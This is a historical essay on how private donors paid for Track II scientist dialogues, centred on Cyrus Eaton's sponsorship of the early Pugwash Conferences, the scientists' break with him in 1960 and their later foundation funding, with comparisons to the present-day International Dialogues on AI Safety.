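# Private funding of scientist dialogues, from Pugwash to AI safety

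## What does a scientist dialogue cost, and why do private donors pay?

A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting on state policy between people who attend as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Scientists of rival powers have met this way since 1957, first over nuclear weapons and now over artificial intelligence, and private donors have paid much of the bill. *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, a short history from the Centre for International Policy Studies (CIPS) in Ottawa, credits the American diplomat Joseph Montville with coining the name in 1980. He called official diplomacy Track One and unofficial diplomacy Track Two. In the early 1960s, before the practice had this name, the former Australian diplomat John Burton sought out people he called "influentials", who were close to power but did not make the decisions. He thought officials would only defend their positions,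 whereas influentials could think more freely and still get a hearing at home. Practitioners usually use the term Track 1.5 for meetings that include serving officials. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) keeps the term Track 2 for meetings with no government participation.

The best-known scientist dialogue, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, began with a press conference in Caxton Hall, London, on 9 July 1955. The philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. In the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), they and nine other signatories warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the whole human species and called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to appraise the danger. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, did so in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. The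 physicist Joseph Rotblat, who signed the manifesto and helped plan the meeting, recalled in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* that the organisers thought it more likely than not to break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants decided unanimously to continue the meetings under a Continuing Committee of five. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest present-day counterpart. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell started them in October 2023 with Andrew Chi-Chih Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London (2026). The Safe AI Forum, a small American non-profit, organises them. In London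 the participants spent three days drafting and signing a statement in which they asked states to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the series to Pugwash, but the comparison is not independent, because Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting.

### The costs

The fullest list of what a scientist dialogue needs describes Pugwash in about 1997, when its annual conferences drew 150 to 250 people and its workshops drew 30 to 50. The table is based on the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Forums and Conferences*.

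| Cost | What Pugwash needed | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Fares to a different country each time | Participants, or their national Pugwash groups, which raised money from foundations, individuals and sometimes governments |
| Host and venue | Food and lodging during the meeting | Generally the host country's Pugwash group |
| Secretariat | Small offices in Cambridge (Massachusetts), London, Geneva and Rome, with three staff and six conscientious objectors | Individuals, foundations and national groups, along with donated services |
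| Papers and proceedings | Conference proceedings and a quarterly newsletter | Not stated |
| Follow-up | Workshop series, joint books and research projects | Not stated |
| Interpreters | Not listed | Not stated |

Hospitality was part of the organisers' method, so a donor who paid only for the conference hall would have missed much of what they wanted to fund. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the Continuing Committee put its guests in good hotels for three to five days and circulated papers beforehand. The committee also set aside small private rooms for unplanned conversations. Banquets, picnics, concerts and walks on the beach gave American and Soviet physicists other chances to talk off the record.

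Follow-up is easy to leave out of a budget, though it may be most of the work. By about 1997, Pugwash had held 24 workshops on nuclear forces since January 1980 and 22 on chemical and biological weapons since 1974. Members of the official negotiating teams came to some of the nuclear workshops and compared notes with outside analysts. People rarely become that frank in one weekend. Somebody also has to keep the list of names, write up each meeting and arrange the next. The Safe AI Forum likewise does research, advises other non-profits and runs workshops between its dialogues.

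No published total exists for the cost of a Pugwash conference or an IDAIS meeting, but the known figures are modest. The largest yearly contribution to the Pugwash offices in about 1997 was $25,000, from the American group. Participants received no fees, and the officers served unpaid. The cash budget therefore understates the real cost, since universities and academies were in effect contributing their professors' time. They also provided rooms. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts, housed the US Pugwash committee for many years, according to the Academy's *Pugwash Conferences*.

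### Why private donors

Governments could easily afford sums of this size, but the dialogues rely on private money, largely because participants need to be able to say that they speak only for themselves. Under the bylaws of Pugwash's governing Council (Pugwash, 2025), members represent no country, government or organisation, and conference guests have attended on similar terms from the start. A physicist whose foreign ministry bought her air ticket can still say that she speaks only for herself, but her hosts will find it harder to believe.

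Governments have their own reasons to keep their distance from unofficial dialogues. In Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), Peter Jones, a Track II scholar at the University of Ottawa, quotes former US secretary of state George Shultz. Shultz recalled that, more than once, he had officials tell a foreign government that the US government was not involved in an unofficial initiative and did not endorse it. That message would have been awkward to deliver if the State Department had been funding the initiative.

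Official money can also discredit a meeting at home. Rotblat wrote that in 1950s America, people who discussed disarmament with Soviet scientists risked being called communists or, at best, dupes. Any sign of Soviet sponsorship would have confirmed the charge. This risk arose in 1960, when the Soviet government was planning a world disarmament congress in Moscow and Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, formally asked the Continuing Committee to send delegates. Rotblat opposed the idea and the committee declined. By Rotblat's account, Topchiev later took him aside and thanked him warmly for defeating the proposal, because a dialogue that had lost its credibility in the West was of no use to Moscow either. The story flatters Rotblat, but the motive he gives Topchiev is believable.

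Private money gave this distance mainly to the Western participants. Kraft and Sachse note that Communist governments chose their Pugwash participants for political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Everyone involved knew this, and the Western organisers accepted it partly because it gave them a channel to the Kremlin.

State support can end quickly, either because a government withdraws it or because circumstances change. The first Pugwash conference was planned for New Delhi in December 1956, with hospitality from the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. The invitations had already gone out when Russell called the meeting off because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. By the time planning resumed, the Indian support was gone, and the organisers turned to the businessman Cyrus Eaton, whose 1955 offer to pay had not yet been taken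 up. Canada's government also used to support Track II work, but Jones reported in 2015 that it no longer did.

Participants cannot simply pay for the dialogues themselves. Some buy their own tickets, but few academics can fund a conference, let alone the office that plans the next one. The dialogues also produce little that could be sold. The talks are private, the reports of Pugwash meetings quote nobody, and if an idea ends up in a treaty, the negotiators will take the credit. Accord's *The dynamics and challenges of funding peace* describes a general mismatch between quiet peacemaking, which needs discretion, a long commitment and a willingness to let others have the credit, and donors, who tend to work in short project cycles, ask for frequent reports and fear political criticism. Foundations can be as prone to these habits as ministries, but they do not have to defend the spending to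 a parliament.

Private money is therefore useful, but it isn't the only option. Jones names the Scandinavian countries and the United States among the governments that have traditionally paid for Track II meetings. The charter that the Pugwash Council adopted in April 2026 lists grants from governments and foundations, individual gifts, contributions from national groups and help in kind (Pugwash, 2026). Having a mix of funders like this probably protects a dialogue more than having any one contribution come from a private source.

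### The forms private money takes

The quickest source of money is a single patron, one rich person who pays for a whole meeting and perhaps lends a house. When the scientists cabled Eaton to ask whether his offer still stood, he said yes at once. The patron can choose the place and date, can expect to attend, and decides alone whether there will be a second meeting.

Foundations more often give a project grant, which pays for a named meeting or piece of work, usually for one to three years. The foundation approves the subject and budget at the start, then reads the report at the end and decides whether to renew. Core support pays an organisation's general costs and lets the recipient choose how to spend the money, so it suits a secretariat. These labels are a rough guide at best. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, a page of the foundation's grant records,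 lists a $300,000 grant for IDAIS in 2025 and a $150,000 grant for its "core support" in 2026. Both run for twelve months and go to the same named programme, so the second may give the organisers more choice in how they spend the money, but it doesn't give them more time to spend it.

An endowment is capital that an organisation invests so that it can live on the income. Donors give up more control with an endowment than with any other arrangement because they have no renewal to withhold, although they may still want a seat on the board. Few dialogues have one. Pugwash set up a foundation in Geneva with a goal of $5 million, which would yield about $200,000 a year at a payout of 4 per cent. The foundation received two-thirds of the 1995 Nobel prize of about $1 million, but it was still far from its goal about two years later.

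An operating foundation runs programmes itself instead of mainly giving grants to others. It can have the most control over a dialogue, because the people who hold the money may also choose whom to invite. How much control it has depends largely on whether it brings in a partner. The Berggruen Institute, which runs its own programmes, held the September 2024 Venice dialogue in its own building, but FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes the event as a partnership with the Safe AI Forum.

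Fiscal sponsorship is a legal arrangement in which an established charity receives and administers funds for a project that has no legal body of its own. It need not bring in new money, but it lets a foundation support a dialogue that does not yet have a bank account. The Safe AI Forum began this way in 2023 under FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports that it had become independent by May 2025. The sponsor is responsible for the money, so it can refuse to spend it. Some ties may remain after the sponsorship ends. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the new organisation's board in a personal capacity.

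### Three tests: independence, continuity and perceived partisanship

How much control a donor could have does not show what the donor did with it. Three tests help to judge particular cases.

A dialogue's independence depends on who sets the agenda and chooses the participants. Jones, in Global Brief, argues that convenors should refuse any money that comes with conditions, say openly who is paying, and organise the process only in ways the participants approve. He argues that convenors who act as somebody's agent soon become known for it and cannot continue, which is plausible when participants can find out, but they can't always. His standard also doesn't cover a funder's earlier decision about which dialogues to support. At Pugwash, the Continuing Committee chose the venues, the programme and the guests, so it appears to have met the test of independence. But the committee kept cursory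 minutes and preferred to settle delicate business in person or by telephone, so a donor's private request would have left little trace.

Continuity means that the meetings outlast a grant. This matters because a Track II dialogue is meant to develop over repeated meetings, as participants learn what the other side cannot concede and come to trust each other a little more. Pugwash has continued since 1957 through many changes of funder. IDAIS held its five meetings in less than three years, too short a time to show what would happen if a main donor left.

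A dialogue can seem partisan if outsiders read the donor's politics into it, even when the donor leaves the agenda alone. A convenor can refuse a donor's conditions but can't control what newspapers say about the donor. Relying on a sole patron for years may therefore help continuity while making the dialogue look more partisan. The founders of Pugwash worried about appearances in matters other than money too. They were wary of the word "peace", which many in the West took for Soviet propaganda, and they tried to invite Western scientists from both left and right. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who had helped plan the first conference, stepped back from Pugwash because he feared that his politics would damage its reputation.

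## What did Cyrus Eaton pay for at Pugwash, and why did the scientists break with him?

Cyrus Eaton came from the village of Pugwash and made his money in Cleveland, Ohio, where he had worked summers for the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller as a student. Nickerson (2013), in *Taking a Stand*, puts his first fortune at about $100 million, from utilities, cars and steel. He lost most of it in the Depression and recovered in the 1940s by risking $40 million on an iron mine in northern Ontario. By the mid-1950s he ran the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway and was one of the most famous businessmen in North America.

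Eaton was planning his own conferences before he heard of Russell's proposal. In December 1954 he announced that he would turn his fifteen-room summer house at Pugwash into Thinkers' Lodge, where scholars from different countries could discuss the problems of the day. He was still arranging the first gathering there when Russell read out the manifesto in London. Four days later, on 13 July 1955, Eaton wrote to Russell and offered to pay for the conference of scientists that the signatories wanted.

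### Conditions on both sides

Eaton's one condition was that the scientists meet at his lodge. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) reports that Russell's circle found this unacceptable. They felt the same about an offer from the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis to pay for a conference in Monte Carlo. Neither man seems to have asked for a say in the agenda, but holding the conference in a rich man's country house or a casino resort would have let the host partly shape how the public saw it. The organisers hoped to find a sponsor who attached no conditions.

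The Suez crisis ended the plan to meet in New Delhi, and Eaton's offer was still open. Nickerson dates the decision to approach him to September 1956, some weeks before the fighting in Egypt began, so the organisers may have been short of money even before they lost their venue. In a letter of 9 January 1957, printed in McMaster University's *there are many advantages in holding the meeting in Canada*, Rotblat advised Russell to accept. He added that he and his colleagues were "a little bit worried" about Eaton's ideas for publicity and were drafting a letter to ask him to leave all publicity to the delegates.

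The scientists therefore set conditions too. They told Eaton that they would control the proceedings and the publicity, and that nobody should confuse their meeting with his own seminars. Eaton could easily enforce his condition because he owned the house, but the scientists had to rely on his restraint while he remained their patron. They could do little to hold him to their conditions except stay away.

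### What he supplied

Eaton supplied nearly everything for the July 1957 meeting. He paid for flights from four continents to Montreal and brought the participants to Nova Scotia by private plane and car. The lodge was too small for everyone, so some slept in private railway cars and others in village homes. They met in a Masonic hall that was also the local schoolroom, on chairs the townspeople lent. Two chefs cooked in a former lobster factory on the wharf.

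Anne Eaton (1957), who was Cyrus Eaton's hostess that week and married him soon afterwards, wrote to her father that the first gathering in the big living room reminded her of a railway waiting room full of silent strangers. The mood had begun to ease the evening before, when Topchiev, the head of the Soviet group, partnered her at croquet and she taught him to knock Eaton's ball into the apple trees. Her letter shows that Eaton's connections mattered as well as his money. Canadian National Railways lent him a steward to run the household and let him park three private railway cars beside the village station.

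Eaton kept paying, in different ways, for two more years. The table draws on Sachse and on a 1960 public letter from the American members of the Continuing Committee, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter (*Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly*, 1960).

| Conference | What Eaton supplied | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, July 1957 | All costs, hosting and office staff | None known |
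| Lac Beauport, Quebec, March 1958 | All costs and office staff | None known |
| Kitzbühel and Vienna, September 1958 | $10,000 towards American travel, and the conference office | Austrian public funds, and $14,000 from other private donors |
| Baden, near Vienna, July 1959 | Secretarial help with the papers | Not stated |
| Pugwash, August 1959 | All costs, hosting and office staff | None known |

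Accounts differ on which conferences Eaton paid for. Sachse says he alone financed the first two. The American committee members credited him with funding three of the first five. Some accounts say he funded the first three, which can't be right, because the third was held in Austria and he was only one contributor to it. Three is correct if it refers to the meetings held in Canada, which were the first, second and fifth conferences.

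The Austrian meeting was the committee's first serious attempt to do without Eaton. Hans Thirring, a Viennese physicist well connected among the Social Democrats, helped to secure public money. Sachse gives no figure for the Austrian contribution, but it did not cover the Americans' travel, so the organisers asked for donations in the United States. About a dozen donors gave a total of $24,000, some as little as $100. Eaton gave $10,000 of it, or 42 per cent, and his staff ran the office in Kitzbühel at his expense. The committee members could truthfully write in 1960 that they had raised most of the funds elsewhere, but no other private donor gave more than $5,000.

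At Baden the scientists went further and took no money from Eaton. Rotblat later judged that conference less effective than the earlier ones, "probably because of the lack of proper organization". Heated arguments between the Americans and Russians about the deadlocked nuclear test ban talks also caused some of the trouble. Within weeks, though, the scientists were back in Pugwash as Eaton's guests to discuss chemical and biological weapons. Sachse takes their return as a sign of how badly they needed the money.

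They also missed his staff. His personal assistant, Betty Royon, ran an office in Cleveland that did work for which a secretariat would now need core support. At Lac Beauport, she and Patricia Lindop, a British radiobiologist, handled nearly 1,000 pages of material and worked through the night so that everyone had a record of the day's talks by morning. After each conference, Royon's office compiled the proceedings, usually several hundred pages long, and mailed them to past participants and heads of government.

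Her office also organised a survey of 35,000 scientists worldwide. In the covering letter, dated March, Russell (1959) asked whether they approved of the Vienna Declaration, the statement on war and the duties of scientists that the third conference had adopted, and what sort of meetings they would like next. About 83 per cent of the 5,000 Soviet recipients replied, compared with 20 per cent of those in the West. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the Soviet part and probably evaluated the answers too, so the high response rate may reflect the Academy's role more than the scientists' own views. Most of the Soviet respondents wanted large open meetings to influence public opinion, while most of the Western ones preferred small conferences or study groups. Russell also explained in the letter that the conferences took their name from Eaton's birthplace and that his money had made the first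 ones possible.

### Two kinds of Pugwash conference

Eaton kept holding his own meetings at Thinkers' Lodge until 1961, and these were also called Pugwash conferences. In 1956 he brought together eleven scholars and officials, including a Chinese and a Soviet participant, to discuss the Middle East. In July 1957 two groups of American college presidents and deans came to the village after the scientists. In 1958 he held an Anglo-American conference on the humanities.

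The scientists kept the Pugwash name after they left the village, though they could have avoided much of the confusion by dropping it. They called the Austrian meeting the Third Pugwash Conference because the name was odd enough for people to remember. Eugene Rabinowitch, the biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, repeatedly asked for a different name because he thought the link with Eaton put off other American donors and compromised the scientists at home. His colleagues mostly put up with the name, partly because they thought any publicity was better than none in the early years.

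Royon's office made the two kinds of meeting harder to tell apart. Royon (1957) wrote to the Indian physicist K. S. Krishnan on railway letterhead and began sending him press cuttings about Eaton's speeches and awards. On 30 October 1958 she sent him two letters addressed to a "Friend of Pugwash" and signed them as director of the Pugwash secretariat. One enclosed a United Nations acknowledgement of a statement by Eaton's humanities conference, and the other a newspaper column about his campaign for better relations with Russia. That December she told everyone who had attended the Austrian conference that American opinion was "swinging rapidly around" to Eaton's position. Recipients could reasonably have concluded that the scientists' conferences were part of Eaton's campaign.

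Newspapers had their own reasons to focus on Eaton, who gave them more to write about than the scientists did. The scientists met in private and issued careful statements that left out their disagreements. Eaton had a press office and was willing to insult the secretary of state, and reporters could also write about his pedigree cattle and thirteen grandchildren. In May 1958 one newspaper reported that he had "dipped into his millions" to sponsor two international conferences of nuclear scientists. The report was accurate, but American members of the committee complained that such stories made them look like "Eaton's puppets".

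### Khrushchev's favourite capitalist

Eaton's public statements made him a liability to the scientists. In May 1958, Mike Wallace interviewed him on national television. Eaton called Soviet education a marvel and said that the Russians did not want war. He predicted that they would want American houses and cars as they came to know the country. He also claimed that the FBI and other American agencies conducted more extensive surveillance than Hitler's agencies had, including the Gestapo. The chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities threatened him with a subpoena, which never arrived.

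As Sachse points out, the North American press almost unanimously applauded Eaton's attack on domestic surveillance in that interview. The scientists had more reason to object to what he did with their own papers. In 1958 he used the proceedings of the Lac Beauport conference as an occasion to write to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev replied at the end of May, praising both the scientists and Eaton. A few days later Eaton issued a public statement calling the reply proof that Russia wanted to meet America halfway. He also discussed the conference, though the Continuing Committee had decided not to publish any of the conference documents.

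That September Eaton visited Khrushchev in Moscow, published an article on the front page of *Pravda* and went straight to the conference in Austria. He insisted on giving one of the closing speeches there, alongside Russell and the president of Austria.

A year later Eaton tried to influence what the scientists said in public. He had just paid for the fifth conference when Khrushchev proposed universal disarmament at the United Nations. Eaton telegraphed Russell and then the rest of the committee, urging them to endorse the proposal immediately. Rabinowitch refused, arguing that the conferences could bring scientists from both sides together only if they kept out of such disputes. In their public letter of 1960, Rabinowitch and his two American colleagues thanked Eaton for never "attempting to influence the composition, program, and conclusions of the conferences". That may be fair to him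 as a host, but it leaves out the telegram asking the organisers to take a Soviet position.

Things got much worse in May 1960. Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed when President Eisenhower refused to apologise for the flights. Khrushchev insulted Eisenhower at a press conference. The next day, he delayed his flight from Orly airport to meet the Eatons, who were landing there on their way to a tour of Eastern Europe. He gave Anne Eaton a bouquet and chatted with the couple in front of the cameras for twenty minutes. Earlier that month, the Soviet news agency had announced that Eaton would receive the Lenin Peace Prize.

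Eaton received it at Pugwash in July, before a crowd of about 5,000. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a Soviet member of the Continuing Committee, flew in to speak. In reply, Eaton mentioned more than twenty conferences "held under the Pugwash name", a total that included the scientists' five conferences as well as his own.

In a 1959 letter to Rotblat, Rabinowitch separated two aims that the scientists were trying to pursue together. The first was to rouse scientists and public opinion, which they could do without being thought respectable. The second, which he considered more important, was to carry messages indirectly between governments, and for that they needed the trust of people in power. Eaton helped with the first aim because he could attract crowds and front-page coverage, but he was a serious problem for the second, at least in Washington.

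### The break, from May to November 1960

Edith Russell, Bertrand Russell's wife, started the formal discussion. In May 1960 she read the introduction that Eaton's office had written for the proceedings of the fourth conference, held at Baden. It called Eaton the founder of the Pugwash movement, though Baden was the only one of the five conferences to which he had given no money. She wrote to Rotblat to demand that the committee publicly correct the record.

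The committee spent much of a three-day meeting in June on the matter. Rotblat thought it was time to weaken the relationship. His colleagues complained that Eaton claimed to be the founder, that he spoke as if the scientists shared his views, and that his statements deterred American foundations, including the Ford Foundation. But nobody wanted to quarrel with a man who had so much influence over newspapers, and Cecil Powell, a British physicist on the committee, advised them to avoid "any formal break". They settled on smaller steps. Royon would lose her job as secretary, a new public relations officer would correct the press, and somebody would write "a true history of Pugwash". They postponed a decision about the name.

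The Soviet members thought all this excessive. Topchiev said that his colleagues were exaggerating the problem and that without Eaton there would have been no meetings. Skobeltsyn said that if Eaton misrepresented the conferences, so did the committee, which called them conferences of scientists when this was not strictly true. The official participants in 1957 had indeed included a law professor. Topchiev and Skobeltsyn did accept the removal of Royon, Eaton's assistant. Her replacement was Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet delegation's interpreter, whom Sachse describes as a KGB man. The committee found him easier to accept than Royon, although the next conference was to be in Moscow and the hosts would have had to supply staff in any case.

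Over the summer, the American presidential campaign made the problem urgent. Several American scientists withdrew from the Moscow conference because they feared attacks at home, and Rotblat had to postpone it until after the election. The committee held a crisis meeting in London on 10 September. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who was likely to become science adviser if John F. Kennedy won, came in Rabinowitch's place. He said that the Americans had worked for two years to win their government's support and now seemed close to getting it. The committee agreed on rules for Moscow that would restrain Eaton without naming him. The invitation list would separate participants from honorary guests, and nobody would issue publicity without consulting the committee.

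Three days later, United Press International reported from Cleveland that "his 'Pugwash Scientists Conference'" would meet in Moscow. Eaton said it would meet there because the State Department would not let Chinese physicists into the United States. The three American committee members, Harrison Brown, Bentley Glass and Rabinowitch, decided not to wait for the Moscow meeting.

Their letter appeared in the *Washington Post* on 24 September and soon after in other newspapers and scientific journals. They wrote that scientists had initiated, planned and run the conferences, and that the committee had never explored an American venue, so the State Department could not have prevented one. They thanked Eaton for his generosity but regretted his "reluctance" to keep it separate from his politics. From then on he could attend only as a guest, not as a sponsor or active participant. They also announced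 that the committee would propose a new name in Moscow.

Brown, Glass and Rabinowitch signed only as the American members. Powell had advised against a public break, and Topchiev and Skobeltsyn had wanted somebody to reason with Eaton privately. Sachse thinks the Americans could still count on the Soviets' tacit consent, because Topchiev had by then understood that he would not reach decision-makers in Washington through Eaton.

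He kept his part of the bargain. When the conference finally opened in Moscow at the end of November, the Soviet hosts used the new publicity rules and their control of the press to keep Eaton quiet, which no Western host had managed. But Topchiev firmly warned against discussing a new name there, so the promised name change did not happen. In 1962 the conferences became the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and each national group could shorten the name as it liked, so the Americans dropped "Pugwash" from theirs.

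### The "true history"

Rotblat's official history, published in 1962, traced the first conference back through the manifesto to the scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb and later campaigned for its control. In his account, Eaton was one of several possible funders, including Onassis, and had agreed to pay anonymously and leave the participants alone. Readers could infer that Eaton had broken his word.

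The promise of anonymity is hard to reconcile with Rotblat's letter of January 1957, in which he was already worrying about Eaton's plans for publicity. Eaton may have given the promise later, and the scientists had certainly asked him to leave the press to them. But he was unlikely to stay anonymous when he had a press office and was hosting the conference in his own house, in a village already associated with his name.

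The later official accounts also have gaps. In his history of the first ten years, Rotblat mentioned the Eatons as guests in Vienna and acknowledged their extensive support, but left out Eaton's closing speech. The usual count of twenty-two participants in 1957 also leaves out Burhop, the left-wing physicist, who was there but whom the organisers listed as staff.

### The Senate report of 1961

The letter was partly meant to calm critics' suspicions, but it did not satisfy them. On 28 May 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee released a 139-page staff analysis of the conferences, with twelve pages on Eaton. Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut was the analysis's chief promoter. The FAS newsletter printed all fifteen of the analysis's conclusions, two of which concerned Eaton directly. The staff wrote that his money had made the conferences possible, that he had shown "strong and unconcealed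 sympathy for Soviet policies", and that the Soviet government had flattered him with honours in return.

The staff used even Eaton's secretarial services as evidence. They complained that the organisers had sent the full proceedings to Khrushchev but had never made them public. The organisers had in fact used the mailing operation in Cleveland to send them to heads of government generally, so naming only Khrushchev gave a very different impression.

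Still, most of the staff's conclusions had little to do with Eaton. The staff objected to Russell's hostility to American policy and the Communist Party's control over the Soviet scientists, and they thought the Americans who attended were politically naive. Replacing Eaton could not have answered these objections. In 1964, four years after the scientists dropped him, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee returned to Soviet attempts to influence the meetings in another staff analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*. The break probably made it easier for cautious Americans to take part, but it did not satisfy the anti-communists in the Senate.

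Eaton wanted the scientists to fight back against Dodd's attack. In June 1961 he wrote about it to Wiesner and other American participants. As quoted in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117514*, he warned them that without public pressure the new administration would continue the "sterile policies" of the former secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. The letter was awkward for Wiesner, who was by then Kennedy's science adviser, and it helps show why he had wanted some distance. That October, Royon wrote to Russell that Dodd had obtained permission to print 6,000 more copies of the study. According to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117543*, a catalogue entry for her letter, she thought people would go on believing the study until those who had attended the conferences challenged it.

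### Who founded Pugwash?

Historians now give two rather different accounts of Eaton. In Sachse's, the scientists needed him at first but later could not keep working with him. She agrees with Topchiev that there would have been no conferences without him, and she shows how much his staff contributed in addition to his money. But he gave the scientists little time to work out how they wanted to present themselves, and his taste for publicity ruined the private channel they were trying to build. The American election then forced them to break with him. In Sachse's account, his politics were sincere but simple, and they matter mainly because of the trouble they caused.

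Eaton's papers in Cleveland support a more generous account. In them he appears as an internationalist with a serious programme that began before the manifesto and continued after the break. He was a leading funder of the American Humanist Association, and he believed that historians, philosophers and artists had as much to contribute to peace as physicists. In 1957 he sponsored a resolution at an international humanist congress calling for a broad conference of experts from many fields. The scientists declined a joint programme with the humanists and offered to exchange a few delegates instead. For Eaton, the July 1957 meeting was one of several at his lodge that summer, and he had no obvious reason to stop calling it his.

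This second account also gives Eaton some credit for how Pugwash works. At his earlier gatherings, guests had talked in private, spoken for themselves and spent half their time outdoors with their families. Russell recalled that he accepted the offer partly because Eaton had held somewhat similar conferences there before. The scientists later adopted this mixture of private talk and leisure, which others called the Pugwash method.

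The claim is convincing for the setting and the hospitality, but weaker for the rules. Russell had his own reasons for wanting scientists who represented nobody. He argued in the 1956 draft invitation that official delegates were too constrained to speak frankly. Nickerson also describes the 1957 programme as largely improvised, with no full schedule and no papers sent round in advance, so Eaton had little format to supply beyond the house and the week's hospitality.

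The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Sachse better explains why the break came in September 1960 and why Americans led it. An election was approaching, and they wanted to protect their chances of joining the next administration. The account based on Eaton's papers better explains why quiet warnings never worked. Eaton thought of himself as a colleague with a larger plan, but the committee treated him as a donor who kept overstepping his role.

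How indispensable Eaton was depends on the year. Sachse's verdict seems right for early 1957, when the organisers had run out of other options. By late 1958 Austria had shown that a government could pay for a conference, and private donors had provided $14,000 without him. He was still useful enough that the scientists went back to him in 1959, but they could probably have continued on a smaller scale without him.

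Eaton's claim to be the founder is wrong, because Russell had issued the manifesto, which called for a conference, before Eaton wrote to him. But the conference was not originally Russell's idea either. According to Nickerson, Russell was unenthusiastic at first, and the call went into the text because the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on it. Joliot-Curie was a prominent Communist, and the Senate staff mentioned "one leading member of the Communist Party of France" in the first of their conclusions. A complete history of the conference's origins would therefore have embarrassed the American scientists nearly as much as Eaton did.

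## Who paid for US–Soviet scientist meetings in the 1960s, after Eaton?

The Ford Foundation, the obvious place to ask for money, had already turned Pugwash down some months before the American scientists broke with Eaton. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, a history of the university exchange programmes, puts Ford's spending on international studies between 1952 and 1969 at almost $300 million. Early in 1960 the Pugwash organisers asked Ford to support their work and a conference they were planning in India. The Continuing Committee's notes from that June give the difficulty as "Pugwash is too political for Ford". Ford also had the impression that Eaton was already giving the scientists enough. Since both objections concerned Eaton's involvement, the scientists could hope that Ford would reconsider once he was gone.

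In July 1960 Russell also drafted a funding appeal to the Gulbenkian and Nuffield foundations, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the oil magnate Paul Getty, among others. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 132403* (2020), a catalogue entry for the draft, attributes the handwritten revisions to Rotblat and mentions no replies.

Ford reconsidered, at least for one conference. The historian Paul Rubinson describes this in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020). After the Moscow conference at the end of 1960, the American committee asked Ford to help pay for the next one, at Stowe, Vermont. Ford's officers apparently answered that more "reliable" people, such as the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, would first have to replace the existing leaders, which meant Rabinowitch. The committee kept Rabinowitch, and Ford still gave an unknown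 amount for Stowe. Ford later spent its money on other things. The evidence for Ford's demand is a letter Rabinowitch wrote about six years afterwards, and he had reason to remember the conversation as blunter than it was. His account gains a little support from a disarmament project at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which first received Ford money in 1963, with Doty as its chairman.

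### The American group's accounts

No single donor took Eaton's place. Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who ran the American Pugwash group, spent much of the decade writing to foundations for money. His papers, which Rubinson used, contain the best record of what the foundations gave.

| Date | State of the American group's accounts |
|---|---|
| September 1962 | $35,805 in hand |
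| 1963 | A budget of $50,000 wanted, and "practically no funds at hand" in June |
| 1964 | About $21,000 received, all but $500 of it spent |
| October 1965 | $27,794 received and $15,376 spent, with $26,450 of expenses still to come |
| End of March 1966 | $45,000 in hand |

According to the October 1965 figures, Feld was about $14,000 short. He was counting on $5,000 from the Christopher Reynolds Foundation, which would still have left him $9,000 short. These were small sums even then. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, converted the 1963 budget of $50,000 into about $410,000 in 2019 money. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and found it hard to imagine an influential series of scientific conferences struggling to raise that much in 2019.

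Six small gifts account for $15,700 of the 1962 balance, less than half of the total, and the origin of the rest is unclear. The Danforth Foundation had given $5,000, the Edgar Stern Fund $3,000, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace $2,500, and the Reynolds Foundation and the Atomic Scientists Foundation $2,000 each. Eaton was still listed as a donor, with $1,200, two years after the Americans' public letter.

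In 1963 Feld tried to find more secure funding for the group. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences had just set up a Pugwash committee, and with its backing he set out to raise $200,000. The group approached about thirty foundations. Feld counted fifteen of them as "flops", and seven of the nine applications still open at that point later failed.

Few of the foundations mentioned politics. The Rockefeller Foundation replied that it did not support conferences. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had other projects under review and would not displace them for Pugwash. The Carnegie Endowment refused a long-term grant but would still consider requests for travel funds. These may have been the real reasons, but a foundation worried about Communists was unlikely to say so in a letter of refusal. Harrison Brown, one of the three signers of the 1960 letter about Eaton, thought in 1964 that the larger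 foundations were "jittery and reluctant to help". By 1965 Feld had a different explanation, which was that most of the group's old supporters were now giving to the civil rights movement.

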